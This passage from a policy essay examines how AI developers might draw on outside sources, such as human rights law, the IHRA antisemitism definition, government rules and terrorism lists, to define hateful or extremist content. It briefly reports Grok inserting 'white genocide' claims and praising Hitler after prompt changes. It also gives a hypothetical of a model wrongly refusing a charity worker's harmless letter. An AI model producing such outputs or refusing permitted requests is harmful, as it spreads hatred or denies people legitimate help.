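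Kolt and colleagues also suggest borrowing the methods of legal interpretation without the content of any statute. These methods could help settle whether being a refugee is one of the "similar traits" in the in-house rule used for the poem. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before them. The rule lists traits, such as race and religion, that people cannot change or should not have to change. Having fled a war arguably fits that description, but supporting a rival football club doesn't. The company would still have written the rule, but it would have a public and consistent way to interpret it.

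### Human rights law as a content standard

Social media companies faced the same question about their authority before AI developers did. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, proposed that platforms write principles of human rights law into their own rules. His proposal relies on Article 19 of the ICCPR, which protects freedom of expression but permits some limits. As Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, explains, a restriction must pass three tests:

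- **Legality:** the rule is public and precise.
- **Legitimate aim:** it protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** it is the least restrictive way to achieve that aim.

Kaye's proposal would give a company with users in many countries one set of standards, and give users and critics a shared vocabulary for challenging its decisions. It could also help the company resist governments. In 2020 Thailand ordered Facebook to block a million-member group that criticised the king. Facebook blocked the group inside Thailand but invoked human rights law and said it would challenge the order. Kaye thinks a government that has accepted duties under that law will find such an argument harder to dismiss than an appeal to the company's own rules.

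Yuval Shany, a law professor who once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, applied this argument to AI in an article with three colleagues that criticised Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, accept that the document mentions values that overlap with human rights, such as privacy and political freedom, but regret that it never uses the term. In their view, human rights law would have given the constitution an "internationally legitimate normative foundation" and a common language for a model that people use under many legal systems. They also want its short list of absolute prohibitions to include serious human rights harms.

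In a shorter article, *In Claude We Trust?*, Shany adds that leaving out the term has practical effects. Important rights, such as freedom of religion, do not clearly appear in the constitution. He also draws a comparison with Anthropic's negotiations with the US Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that protections agreed in a contract seem weaker than universally accepted ones built into the model. An outside standard would make it more obvious if Anthropic gave way, though the company could still remove it, as it did with the Universal Declaration.

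Two posts from the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on online safety, make recommendations based on human rights. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues argue that a public commitment to human rights would help keep a company consistent across countries and under political pressure. In *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

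### What the treaties leave open

The main difficulty is that states wrote human rights law to restrain themselves. Benesch notes that a government may restrict speech to protect national security, but a company has none to protect. The legality test normally requires a body with the power to make law, which companies lack. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, observes that supporters of the proposal have reduced this test to a demand for clear and transparent rules. She argues that if a company can also pursue almost any aim in the public interest, all that remains is the common-sense idea that rules should reasonably serve a reasonable purpose.

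Dvoskin also questions whether states ever agreed to this use of the treaties. In 2003 a UN sub-commission approved draft norms that would have given companies the same general duties as states. Many governments and businesses objected, and the UN's main human rights body declined to endorse the draft. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed in 2011, ask companies to avoid infringing people's rights and to address harm they are involved in. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, meant companies to use the treaties as a list of recognised rights, not as rules that applied to them directly. A developer that adopts Article 19 as its content standard therefore can't claim that 90% of the world's governments have approved this use of it.

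A chatbot also resembles a state less than a social network does. Facebook stops a user from reaching an audience when it deletes a post, but a user can still write and publish a leaflet that a model refuses to write. The refusal restricts expression less, so it is unclear how strictly the necessity test should apply. Human rights law gives little guidance on when a company must help someone express an opinion.

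Even where the law clearly applies, it often permits a restriction without requiring one. Benesch says the ICCPR specifies only two kinds of speech that states should restrict, propaganda for war and the incitement covered by Article 20. For everything else, the treaty supplies a process for making rules, so two platforms could both follow it and end up with different rules. She still thinks that large platforms should comply with human rights law, but that someone must first interpret it for them, because they can't use it "right off the shelf". That work would include reconciling the ICCPR with the broader speech bans in the racial discrimination convention.

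Douek is more doubtful, and asks whether consulting human rights law would ever lead a platform's lawyer to adopt a policy they would not have adopted anyway. The law adds little on incitement to genocide, which everyone already agrees platforms should remove. In harder cases, the law differs between regions. The EU's highest court has allowed, and may sometimes require, automatic filters that block unlawful material as users upload it, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censorship before publication.

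Holocaust denial was a hard case for Facebook, which allowed it for years despite public anger. One legal scholar argued that the company lacked a justification for this policy and could have found one in human rights law. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in late 2020. It could have defended either policy by citing the Human Rights Committee, which had accepted Faurisson's conviction but later objected to laws against mistaken opinions about history. The objection, however, concerned legal penalties, which platforms don't impose.

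Douek worries that companies will gain legitimacy they haven't earned, since they can adopt the language of human rights without changing much. She points to the Global Network Initiative, which technology companies and civil society groups founded in 2008 to protect users' rights. Its checks failed to reveal how much data some members were sharing with the US government, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from it in 2013.

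Citing an authority can hide the fact that the developer chose it. A developer that wants its model to write a call for shops to stop serving Ruritanians can cite the EU's decision on racism, while one that wants a refusal can cite the racial discrimination convention. Each can tell users that it is simply following international law. Users can judge that claim only if the developer publishes its reasons for choosing one text over the other.

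A body's authority may also be limited to the purpose for which it wrote a definition. IHRA's members agreed to non-binding working definitions, so their agreement is little evidence that a model should refuse everything those definitions cover. A group that monitors antisemitism can record a doubtful incident, mark it as doubtful and remove it later, but a student whom a model refuses to help with an essay gets no such correction. A developer that uses such a definition, or the UN Strategy's, to decide what a model refuses has to give its own justification for that stricter consequence.

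### The Oversight Board and Black Pete

The Oversight Board is the best test so far of human rights law as a content standard. Meta created it to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust. Its members are independent experts, and Meta must carry out their rulings on individual posts. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel says the Board applies human rights standards because they offer an external, global benchmark when a company's incentives conflict with the public interest. She is a member of the Board, so she has a stake in its success.

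In April 2021 the Board ruled on a video of a child meeting adults dressed as Saint Nicholas and Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), his companion in Dutch folklore. The two adults playing Black Pete wore blackface. Facebook had banned blackface caricatures of Black people in August 2020 and removed the video under that rule. The Board upheld the removal after applying the three tests in Article 19.

The tests of legality and legitimate aim had little effect on the outcome, because Facebook had published its rule and protecting Black people from discrimination is plainly a legitimate aim. Dvoskin's review of decisions up to August 2022 found that the Board had never rejected the aim of a Facebook content rule. The case therefore depended mainly on whether removing the video was necessary and proportionate.

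The majority's decision depended on whether blackface caused "objective harm" or only "subjective offense". They relied on experts who had found that such images reinforce harmful stereotypes, can damage people's self-esteem and can contribute to intimidation. A minority of the Board saw too little evidence linking this video to those harms. They also thought that harm built up from many small insults was hard to distinguish from offence. Waldron's account of hate speech raised the same difficulty for the comic poem, and Article 19 doesn't resolve it.

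The Board also accepted that human rights law would not let a state impose a general ban on blackface. Dvoskin finds it odd that a company could meet its human rights responsibilities by adopting a rule that the same law would forbid a government to adopt. The ruling is easier to defend if companies may set stricter limits than states because they can't fine or imprison anyone. But then the limit comes from the company's judgement, and citing the treaty gives that limit little extra authority.

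Dvoskin's broader complaint is that the Board presents political choices as expert findings. She argues that this shifts power to human rights specialists while appearing to give it to the public. The disagreement over the video supports her complaint, because the members on each side were applying the same law to the same facts. But critics can identify the exact point of disagreement only because the Board published its reasoning. If an in-house team had made the same judgement, users might have seen only a notice that the video had broken a rule.

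In April 2025 the Oversight Board considered two Facebook posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. A majority agreed with Meta that the posts should stay up because they did not clearly advocate segregation or call for violence or discrimination (Oversight Board, *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag*, 2025). South Africa's Human Rights Commission had told the Board that the country's Supreme Court of Appeal had already found gratuitous display of the flag to be hate speech (Politicsweb, *Commission says flag, like OK symbol, constitutes "hate speech"*, 2024). A developer who followed the Board might let its model design a poster with the flag, while one who followed the court might have the model refuse.

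The Black Pete video did not call for violence or discrimination either. But Facebook had a specific rule against blackface and seems to have had no equivalent rule against the flag. In both cases the Board agreed with what Meta had done, so the company's own rules may have mattered more than the treaty. However, the Board has overturned Meta in most of the cases it has decided.

The Board's procedure may be more useful to an AI developer than its decisions. The Oversight Board (2026) upheld a permanent ban on a user who had threatened a journalist, but criticised Meta's process for disabling accounts and called for more transparency. Claude's users have no comparable body. Nossel objects that Anthropic's constitution provides no appeals or independent review, and argues that Claude should be able to explain why it declined to answer a question. A user whose request was refused could cite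 an outside definition, but someone would still have to review the complaint.

### Asking the public

A developer could instead ask people directly what its model should do. Kolt and colleagues mention a few such experiments as exceptions to the general lack of public participation in AI alignment.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped voters with similar opinions, and the researchers kept statements that had support across the groups. They turned these into a constitution and trained a model on it.

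About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias. A company can therefore train a usable model on rules the public helped to write.

The method is less suited to defining hate speech, because it drops the statements on which the groups disagree. Most people would support a rule against racial hatred, but a rule on whether a joke about refugees counts as hatred would probably divide them and so be left out of the constitution. The developer would then have to decide the disputed cases itself.

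For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained the rankings. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. According to a follow-up post by OpenAI, the ratings ran from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and nobody else rated the criteria a participant had written.

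The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and it agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the spec matches public opinion, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model's rankings. The participants also never read the spec.

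The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of them. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with a higher level of authority. Its rules on hateful content and extremism are at the highest level, so the public has the least influence over how those terms are defined. OpenAI also acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

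Neither group of participants had a democratic mandate. In both cases the company chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and people who disliked the result could not vote anyone out or appeal. OpenAI's participants also had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Public input still shows how people react to the answers a chatbot actually gives, which a treaty or statute doesn't.

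Both experiments mostly measured which rules or answers people preferred, but legitimacy depends on whether people would accept a result they dislike. A developer could test this by showing participants how rival definitions handle the refugee poem and the call for a boycott, then asking which definition they would accept even when they disliked the result.

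## Who can capture a definition?

A body with a good claim to define a term can still lose control of the definition. An interested party can influence the drafting or use the finished text for a purpose the drafters did not intend. IHRA's working definition of antisemitism is the best-documented case of a dispute over drafting and use. A government can also bypass the outside body and tell developers directly what their models may say. China and the United States have both issued rules for models.

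### Who wrote the IHRA definition?

The IHRA definition of antisemitism began at the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia (EUMC), an EU agency that needed a common standard for counting antisemitic incidents. The American Jewish Committee (AJC), an advocacy organisation, says in its *IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism* (2020) that it drafted the text with other Jewish experts and the agency's leadership. The EUMC issued the definition in early 2005 to help monitors and law enforcement.

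IHRA took up the text a decade later. One of the people who promoted it there told Israel National News that he proposed the EUMC version with slight amendments because there was no time to write a new one. IHRA decides by consensus, so he and his allies spent about three years persuading all 31 member governments. The governments adopted the definition in Bucharest on May 26, 2016.

The core of the text in IHRA (2016) calls antisemitism "a certain perception of Jews" that may show itself as hatred. This is too vague to decide many cases, so most of the work falls to eleven examples. Four do not mention Israel: supporting the killing of Jews in the name of an extremist ideology, spreading stereotypes such as a world Jewish conspiracy, blaming Jews as a people for one person's wrongdoing, and denying the Holocaust. The other seven do:

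- claiming that the Jewish people or the Israeli state made up the Holocaust or overstated it
- alleging that Jews put Israel's interests ahead of those of the country they are citizens of
- denying Jews' right to self-determination, for instance by calling the existence of a State of Israel racist
- expecting behaviour from Israel that nobody expects of other democracies
- using classic antisemitic images, such as the blood libel, to describe Israel or Israelis
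- comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis
- holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does

Jewish organisations know more than anyone about how antisemitism appears in practice, and a definition written without them would have little legitimacy, so their involvement isn't in itself evidence of capture. But some of them also defend Israel in public debate, and the people whose speech is most likely to be judged antisemitic under the seven Israel examples, Palestinians above all, seem to have had no comparable role in the drafting. A developer therefore has more reason to look closely at those seven examples than at the other four.

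### From counting incidents to judging speech

Kenneth Stern is the best-known critic of how people now use the definition. He ran AJC's work on antisemitism and describes himself as the definition's lead drafter. He told Canadian senators in December 2025 that the definition's main purpose was to help data collectors compare levels of antisemitism across Europe. Stern (2025) explained that the drafters included examples about Israel because certain statements about it correlate with the level of antisemitism in a society.

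A correlation is useful for statistics even when it misleads about individuals. If hostile slogans about Israel become more common whenever attacks on Jews do, counting the slogans helps to track the danger, even though some of the people chanting them have nothing against Jews. But a university disciplining a student, or a model refusing to write an essay, has to be right about the particular case.

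In *Written Testimony of Kenneth S. Stern* (2025), Stern told the US Senate that advocates began using the definition of antisemitism in civil rights complaints against American universities in 2010. The complaints cited films supporting a boycott of Israel, classroom materials, and an event called "Arabs and the Holocaust". He points out that a growing number of young Jews oppose Zionism for religious reasons, and he doesn't want a government to rule on that argument. Stern says he is a Zionist and accepts that anti-Zionism can be antisemitic, as when someone takes an old conspiracy theory and replaces "Jew" with "Israel".

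One of his weaker objections is that the definition could apply to Christians who believe the Gospels, because one example mentions claims that Jews killed Jesus. But that example covers using such claims "to characterize Israel or Israelis", so a model applying it carefully could still summarise the Gospel of John.

Other participants in the drafting reject Stern's account of his role. In the Executive Council of Australian Jewry's *Open letter on the origins of the IHRA working definition*, they describe months of joint work by about twenty people and call the claim that he was the primary drafter "simply not true". The definition's purpose is also disputed. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British group that supports the definition, says it was meant for police forces, prosecutors and governments. That is a wider audience than data collectors, but helping a police officer recognise an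 antisemitic motive for an assault is still different from deciding which opinions a student may express.

### The case for the definition

Supporters of the IHRA definition point first to the text's limits. Its title calls it "non-legally binding". It exempts criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country", and its examples only "could" be antisemitic, "taking into account the overall context". An article defending the definition in Fathom, a journal about Israel, stresses that nobody should apply the examples without analysing the context.

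They also point to the definition's support among Jews. According to its position paper, AJC "unequivocally endorses" the definition, as do most other major Jewish organisations. Stern blamed right-wing groups for a 2019 executive order telling US agencies to consider the definition. Levick replied in *No, right-wing Jews aren't 'weaponizing anti-Semitism'* that AJC and the Anti-Defamation League had backed the order too. The European Commission's *Definition of antisemitism* cites a survey in which the vast majority of Jewish Europeans considered the kinds of conduct in the definition's examples antisemitic.

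The survey is good evidence that the definition describes what Jews experience, and a developer should take it seriously. But it doesn't establish what should happen to someone who makes one of the statements. The definition is labelled "non-binding", but it becomes binding once an institution writes it into its own rules. Religion News Service reported that, shortly before a $220 million settlement with the Trump administration, Columbia University agreed to use the definition and its examples in its disciplinary process.

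### Two rivals

Scholars who thought the IHRA text confused antisemitism with criticism of Israel published the Jerusalem Declaration in March 2021, with about 200 signatories. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and adds fifteen guidelines, including a list of positions on Israel that are not antisemitic in themselves. The Nexus Document, from an American group now called the Nexus Project, treats harsh criticism of Israel and opposition to Zionism as legitimate unless they rest on hostility to Jews or deny Jews alone the right to self-determination.

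The table gives likely readings of four statements that a user might ask a model to defend in an essay.

| Statement | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews secretly control the banks." | Antisemitic | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "British Jews are to blame for what Israel does." | Antisemitic | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| "Israel should become one state with equal rights for Jews and Palestinians." | Arguable: may deny self-determination | Not in itself | Not in itself |
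| "Israel's government is behaving like the Nazis." | Could be, depending on context | Probably not in itself | Probably not in itself |

The two rival definitions have far less institutional support than IHRA's, and they also come from people with a stake in the debate. The Jerusalem Declaration's drafters set out to challenge the IHRA text, and the Nexus Project is affiliated with the research centre that Stern directs.

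IHRA's definition is also easier to automate than the Jerusalem Declaration, an advantage that has little to do with its merits. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, used language models to find antisemitic posts on Facebook and Telegram. They built on IHRA's definition, explaining that the Jerusalem Declaration relies on context and intent, which the text of a post rarely reveals. If other researchers choose for the same reason, IHRA's definition will shape more of the data used to train and test models. Many models' answers already reflect it most closely, as Patel and colleagues found when they asked eight of them to define antisemitism.

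Researchers also add to the definition when they turn it into labelling instructions. Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019), in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, found that the IHRA text worked for tweets only after they had spelled out what it leaves implicit. The definition mentions stereotypes about Jews without listing most of them, so they compiled a list from the scholarly literature. They also chose to judge the message regardless of the sender's intent, so even a bot posting random lines of Shakespeare could produce an antisemitic tweet. Wiedemann and Wehrend's instructions divided antisemitism into 26 categories, but their two labellers reached moderate agreement or better on only 16 of them. Whoever writes such instructions for a developer can widen or narrow an outside definition without changing its wording.

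### Adoptions and reversals in 2026

Institutions adopted and dropped the definition throughout 2026. On January 1 New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, revoked an executive order that had adopted it for the city. WABC's *Mayor Zohran Mamdani revokes Eric Adams' executive orders on Israel* (2026) notes that he revoked every order his predecessor had issued after being indicted for corruption, not just this one. In February the chairman of the US Senate HELP Committee wrote to Mamdani to object (Senate HELP Committee, 2026).

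The Australian state of New South Wales used the IHRA definition of antisemitism in a terrorism case. Mohommed Farhat had set fire to a car and sprayed "Fuk Israel" on cars and buildings in a Sydney suburb with many Jewish residents. The state wanted to supervise him after his release and argued that the slogan was antisemitic. Justice Desmond Fagan found that Farhat was a "vandal for hire" who had been paid $4,000 and had no ideology, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Supreme Court Confirms that Criticising Israel Is Not Antisemitism* (2026). In reasons published in August, he called the IHRA definition "verbose and imprecise" and relied on the ordinary Australian meaning of "antisemitism", prejudice against Jewish people.

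Jewish organisations called the ruling a serious setback (The Australian Jewish News, *Jewish groups condemn court’s antisemitism findings*). The state decided not to appeal after its lawyers advised that it had "no prospect of success" (Wingerei, 2026, *Appeal abandoned. Rejection of IHRA antisemitism definition to stand*).

The IHRA text arguably didn't support the state's case anyway, since people direct the same curse at many other countries. But a prosecutor could argue that spraying it in a Jewish neighbourhood supplies the "overall context" that makes it antisemitic. The context clause can therefore widen the definition as well as narrow it, although supporters present it as a safeguard.

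In November, by contrast, Italy's parliament passed a law on antisemitism that refers to the IHRA definition. The final vote was 147 to 93. The law provides for monitoring, education, action against online antisemitism and a three-year national strategy. The Union of Italian Jewish Communities welcomed it, but Amnesty International Italy objected that it "anchors all the activities and measures" to the definition (Cregor, 2026, *Italy formally adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism*). The same month, the city council of Santee, California, unanimously adopted the definition (Israel National News, 2026, *California city unanimously adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism*).

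Arguments about the definition can also block measures that most people support. At the European Youth Forum in November, delegates tried to vote on the definition separately from the rest of a motion against antisemitism. The European Union of Jewish Students then withdrew the whole motion, according to *European Youth Forum rejects call for tougher action on antisemitism* (Cregor, 2026).

On December 2 the University of Edinburgh's Senate voted by 88 to 27, with 21 abstentions, to recommend dropping the IHRA definition of antisemitism. The university's executive will decide whether to do so. Four members of the university's Jewish Staff Network wrote the motion. They complain that the university adopted the definition in 2020 without properly consulting staff, publishing a record of its consultation or explaining why it preferred IHRA to the alternatives (The Jerusalem Post, *University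 of Edinburgh's Senate votes to rescind IHRA antisemitism definition*). The Union of Jewish Students was "appalled" and argues that Jewish students should decide, and that they have repeatedly voted unanimously for the definition (Sinclair, 2026, *Edinburgh University Senate votes in favour of dropping IHRA antisemitism definition*).

Both sides in Edinburgh can therefore claim to represent Jews at the university. A developer that consulted only one of them could truthfully say it had asked the Jewish community.

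### When governments write rules for models

A government that controls what models say doesn't need to capture anyone else's definition. The table compares the main Chinese and American texts.

| Text | Operative terms | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI (in force August 2023) | "Uphold the Core Socialist Values"; no subversion, separatism, extremism or ethnic hatred, among other things | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, and their users |
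| China's basic security requirements (February 2024; national standard since November 2025) | 31 risks, including content that violates the "core socialist values" and "discriminatory content" | Formally recommended, but regulators use it when they assess public services |
| US executive order on "woke AI" (July 2025) | Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts |
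| US budget office guidance (December 2025) | Contracts must require compliance with two "Unbiased AI Principles" | Federal agencies buying language models |

China's Interim Measures also prohibit content that harms the country's image. The security requirements turn these broad terms into tests. Under the 2024 version, a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company needs another 500 that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. This second test stops a company from avoiding political subjects altogether. The answers must also follow the content rules, so the government influences what models say about those subjects as well as what they leave out.

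Much of the Chinese vocabulary would look normal in a European statute, such as the discrimination category, which covers traits like ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. As with Russia's extremism law, the danger comes from the other terms in the list and from officials who answer to no independent court. A developer could borrow the discrimination category without much risk, but a rule that used "Chinese law's definition of harmful content" would also cover peaceful calls for multi-party elections.

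The effects can extend beyond China, because people elsewhere download models that Chinese companies may have trained to pass these tests. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. This finding would be more convincing from an independent body, because the center belongs to a rival government.

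The American order was a reaction to what the Trump administration saw as capture by the left. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, in pictures. It sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty, which few people would object to. On the second, the order is not neutral itself, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. Its example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes as including "transgenderism" and "systemic racism".

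The order still leaves suppliers considerable freedom. It allows a developer to build in ideological judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the system prompt and the behaviour spec. The budget office's guidance tells agencies to obtain a model's acceptable use policy and documentation, and to make sure users can report answers that break the principles.

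Suppose a supplier follows the UN's definition of hate speech, and its model refuses to write a speech mocking transgender people. An official might call the refusal an ideological judgement. The supplier could reply that it has published the definition, but the order doesn't settle whether publishing it is enough if the user never reads it.

In China, a company can't lawfully offer a chatbot to the public without accepting the rules. A company that refuses the American terms loses only government customers, and it can challenge the order in court. But federal contracts are valuable, and a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. If it changes its general model instead, the purchasing rule will also affect people who have no connection with federal agencies.

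### Are in-house rules any safer?

A company's owner, its customers and the government of the day can all influence a rule written in-house. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had promoted similar claims. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. That July, Grok praised Hitler in a series of posts after it was given instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people. xAI then removed the instructions. No one outside the company had to approve the change in either case.

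Advertisers have influenced the rules of social media companies. In July 2020 more than 1,000 businesses stopped advertising on Facebook in a campaign against hate speech. Facebook had announced stricter rules for hateful adverts shortly before the boycott began, and it banned Holocaust denial that October, although it gave other reasons for doing so. Many people would welcome both changes, but advertisers answer to their own customers and may be just as keen to avoid honest discussion of a massacre. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that the adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers could still influence the company's rules on what ChatGPT will discuss.

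Political pressure is harder to prove. On January 7, 2025, two weeks before President Trump took office, Meta loosened its hateful conduct policy and began allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Meta presented the change as a return to free expression. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure. Whatever Meta's motive, a developer whose own rule was tied to Meta's policy would have lost its protection against such insults the same day.

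Every member government must consent to a change in IHRA's definition, whereas a single xAI employee can apparently rewrite Grok's prompt. An outside definition therefore protects the wording better than an in-house rule does. The drawback is that a bad definition in a statute may last for decades, while a company can correct a bad prompt within hours. An outside definition also offers much less protection against capture of how the wording is applied, because the developer still writes the labelling instructions, chooses the examples and decides what the model refuses.

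### Remedies

One remedy is to require several sources to agree before the model refuses anything, but this works only if the sources are independent. Italy, Santee, Columbia and the US State Department have all used the IHRA definition, so counting them as four sources would give whoever influenced its original drafting four votes. A developer should count separately drafted texts, and check whether the same organisations or governments were behind them.

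Another option is to use only what rival definitions share, as Halevy and colleagues did with IHRA and the Jerusalem Declaration. The model would then refuse to defend the first two statements in the table, but could write essays defending the other two. This prevents one side from using a broad definition to silence the other, but it gives a veto to whoever publishes the narrowest definition. If a government that denies a genocide published its own definition of denial, and the developer counted it, the shared definition would no longer cover denial of that genocide. So the developer has to decide which definitions are serious enough to count, and defend that choice in public.

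A human rights override would require the model to ignore an outside definition when it restricts speech that human rights law clearly protects. It would be most useful against blatant capture, such as Russia's ban on the "international LGBT movement" or China's rule about the national image. It would help less in deciding whether a model should write an essay comparing Israel to Nazi Germany, since people on both sides can appeal to human rights. The override would work better as a few specific guarantees than as a general reference to human rights treaties. For example, the developer could promise that no outside definition will stop its model from criticising a government, reporting documented facts or explaining what a peaceful movement believes. A company operating in mainland China couldn't keep that promise there, but users elsewhere would at least know which guarantees it had dropped.

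An override of this kind only stops a definition from restricting too much. It doesn't help when someone captures a definition to remove a group's protection, so the developer also needs a minimum list of protected groups that outside changes cannot shorten.

The easiest remedy is for the developer to publish who it consulted, what they advised, who paid them, and why it rejected the alternatives. This makes capture easier to detect, though it can't prevent it. Stern and his former colleagues are still arguing about who wrote a text from 2005, and a full drafting record might have settled it. For a rule on antisemitism, the record should include Jewish organisations that support IHRA's definition, Jews who oppose it, and Palestinians whose speech it may restrict. It should also cover the people who wrote the labelling instructions, since they may have influenced the model's answers more than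 anyone at IHRA did.

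## What happens when the outside definition changes?

An outside definition can change even if nobody has captured it. When the UK replaced its definition of extremism in March 2024, any rule tied to the 2011 wording went out of date. Changes in wording are easy to spot because anyone can compare the two versions.

People can also start applying the same words differently. In 2020, the appeal court in Cologne applied the phrase "segments of the population" in Germany's Criminal Code to women, although legislators had not changed the phrase. A developer that checked only the statute would have missed this shift.

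The institution behind a definition can change too. A new government may replace an agency's leaders, and the agency may then publish different advice under the same name and web address. This is probably the hardest change for a developer to handle, because the reference in its rule still looks correct.

### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual broadening of psychology's concepts of harm. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept can expand to cover new kinds of behaviour, as "bullying" did when it came to include behaviour at work as well as at school. It can also expand to cover milder cases. Psychologists once used "prejudice" mainly for open hostility, but many now include subtle or unconscious bias.

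Some evidence supports him. Haslam and his colleagues analysed decades of psychology abstracts and found that "trauma", for example, had come to be used in a wider range of contexts. A 2018 experiment in *Science* suggests one possible cause. David Levari and colleagues showed people a series of dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

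A developer's labellers could make the same mistake. If training removes most of the crude racism from a model's answers, labellers will see fewer clear cases and may start marking mild jokes as hateful, even though nobody has changed the definition.

Other findings count against a general trend. Haslam and a colleague compared editions of the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses and found that its criteria had not become looser overall between 1980 and 2013. Some had loosened and others had tightened. In another study, his group found that the words used alongside "anxiety" and "depression" had become more severe over time, not milder as the group had expected.

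None of this research tested official definitions of hate speech, which have both narrowed and broadened. In *Whatcott*, the Supreme Court of Canada narrowed a provincial ban, and Meta loosened its own policy in January 2025. Broadening is not always a mistake, since a court that extends protection to women may be correcting an oversight. A developer that notices a definition broadening therefore still has to decide whether to follow it.

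### A group that left the lists

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) is a Syrian Islamist group that grew out of al-Nusrah Front, al-Qaida's former branch in Syria. On November 27, 2024, it led an offensive that soon brought down President Bashar al-Assad, as Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025) recounts. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025. Governments that wanted to work with the new Syrian leadership still had HTS on their terrorism lists.

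| Date | List | Who came off |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2025 | US foreign terrorist organisations | HTS |
| October 2025 | UK proscribed organisations | HTS |
| November 6, 2025 | UN sanctions on ISIS and al-Qaida | Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab |
| August 24, 2026 | US "specially designated global terrorists" | HTS |

The reasons for these removals combined facts about the group with foreign policy. In *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay’at Tahrir Al-Sham*, US Secretary of State Rubio (2025) cited the group's announced dissolution, the new government's commitment to fight terrorism, and President Trump's promise of sanctions relief. The UK government's aim, according to *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*, was closer engagement with Syria, which it said would help work on migration and chemical weapons. Ministers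 decided after consulting across government and with operational partners (Hansard, 2025). The Washington Institute's *Delisting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* calls the American decision unprecedented. HTS had been on the US list under various names for nearly thirteen years.

The UN Security Council voted 14 to 0, with China abstaining, to remove the two men (United Nations, 2025). The resolution did not remove the group. The United States and Britain lifted their own sanctions on Sharaa the next day.

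For more than a year, HTS was off one US government list but still on another. After the July 2025 decision, a State Department spokesperson told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that HTS remained on the second list as an alias of al-Nusrah Front. The department removed it from that list only in August 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026). During those months, a model following a rule about "groups the US has designated as terrorist" could have classified HTS either way.

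A model that finished training in early 2025 and was still in use that December would wrongly say that Britain bans HTS. If a charity worker in Manchester asked it to write a letter to a Syrian minister about rebuilding a school, it might refuse, or warn her that she could be supporting a banned group. The model would also miss bans introduced after its training. Britain banned Palestine Action in July 2025, so the model would probably help a user in Leeds make a placard supporting the group, even though displaying it had become a crime.

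A model that has only the current list can be wrong too. If a historian asks whether HTS was banned in Britain in 2019, the correct answer is still yes. The model therefore needs the dates when each group was added to and removed from a list, as well as the names.

### A health authority that changed its advice

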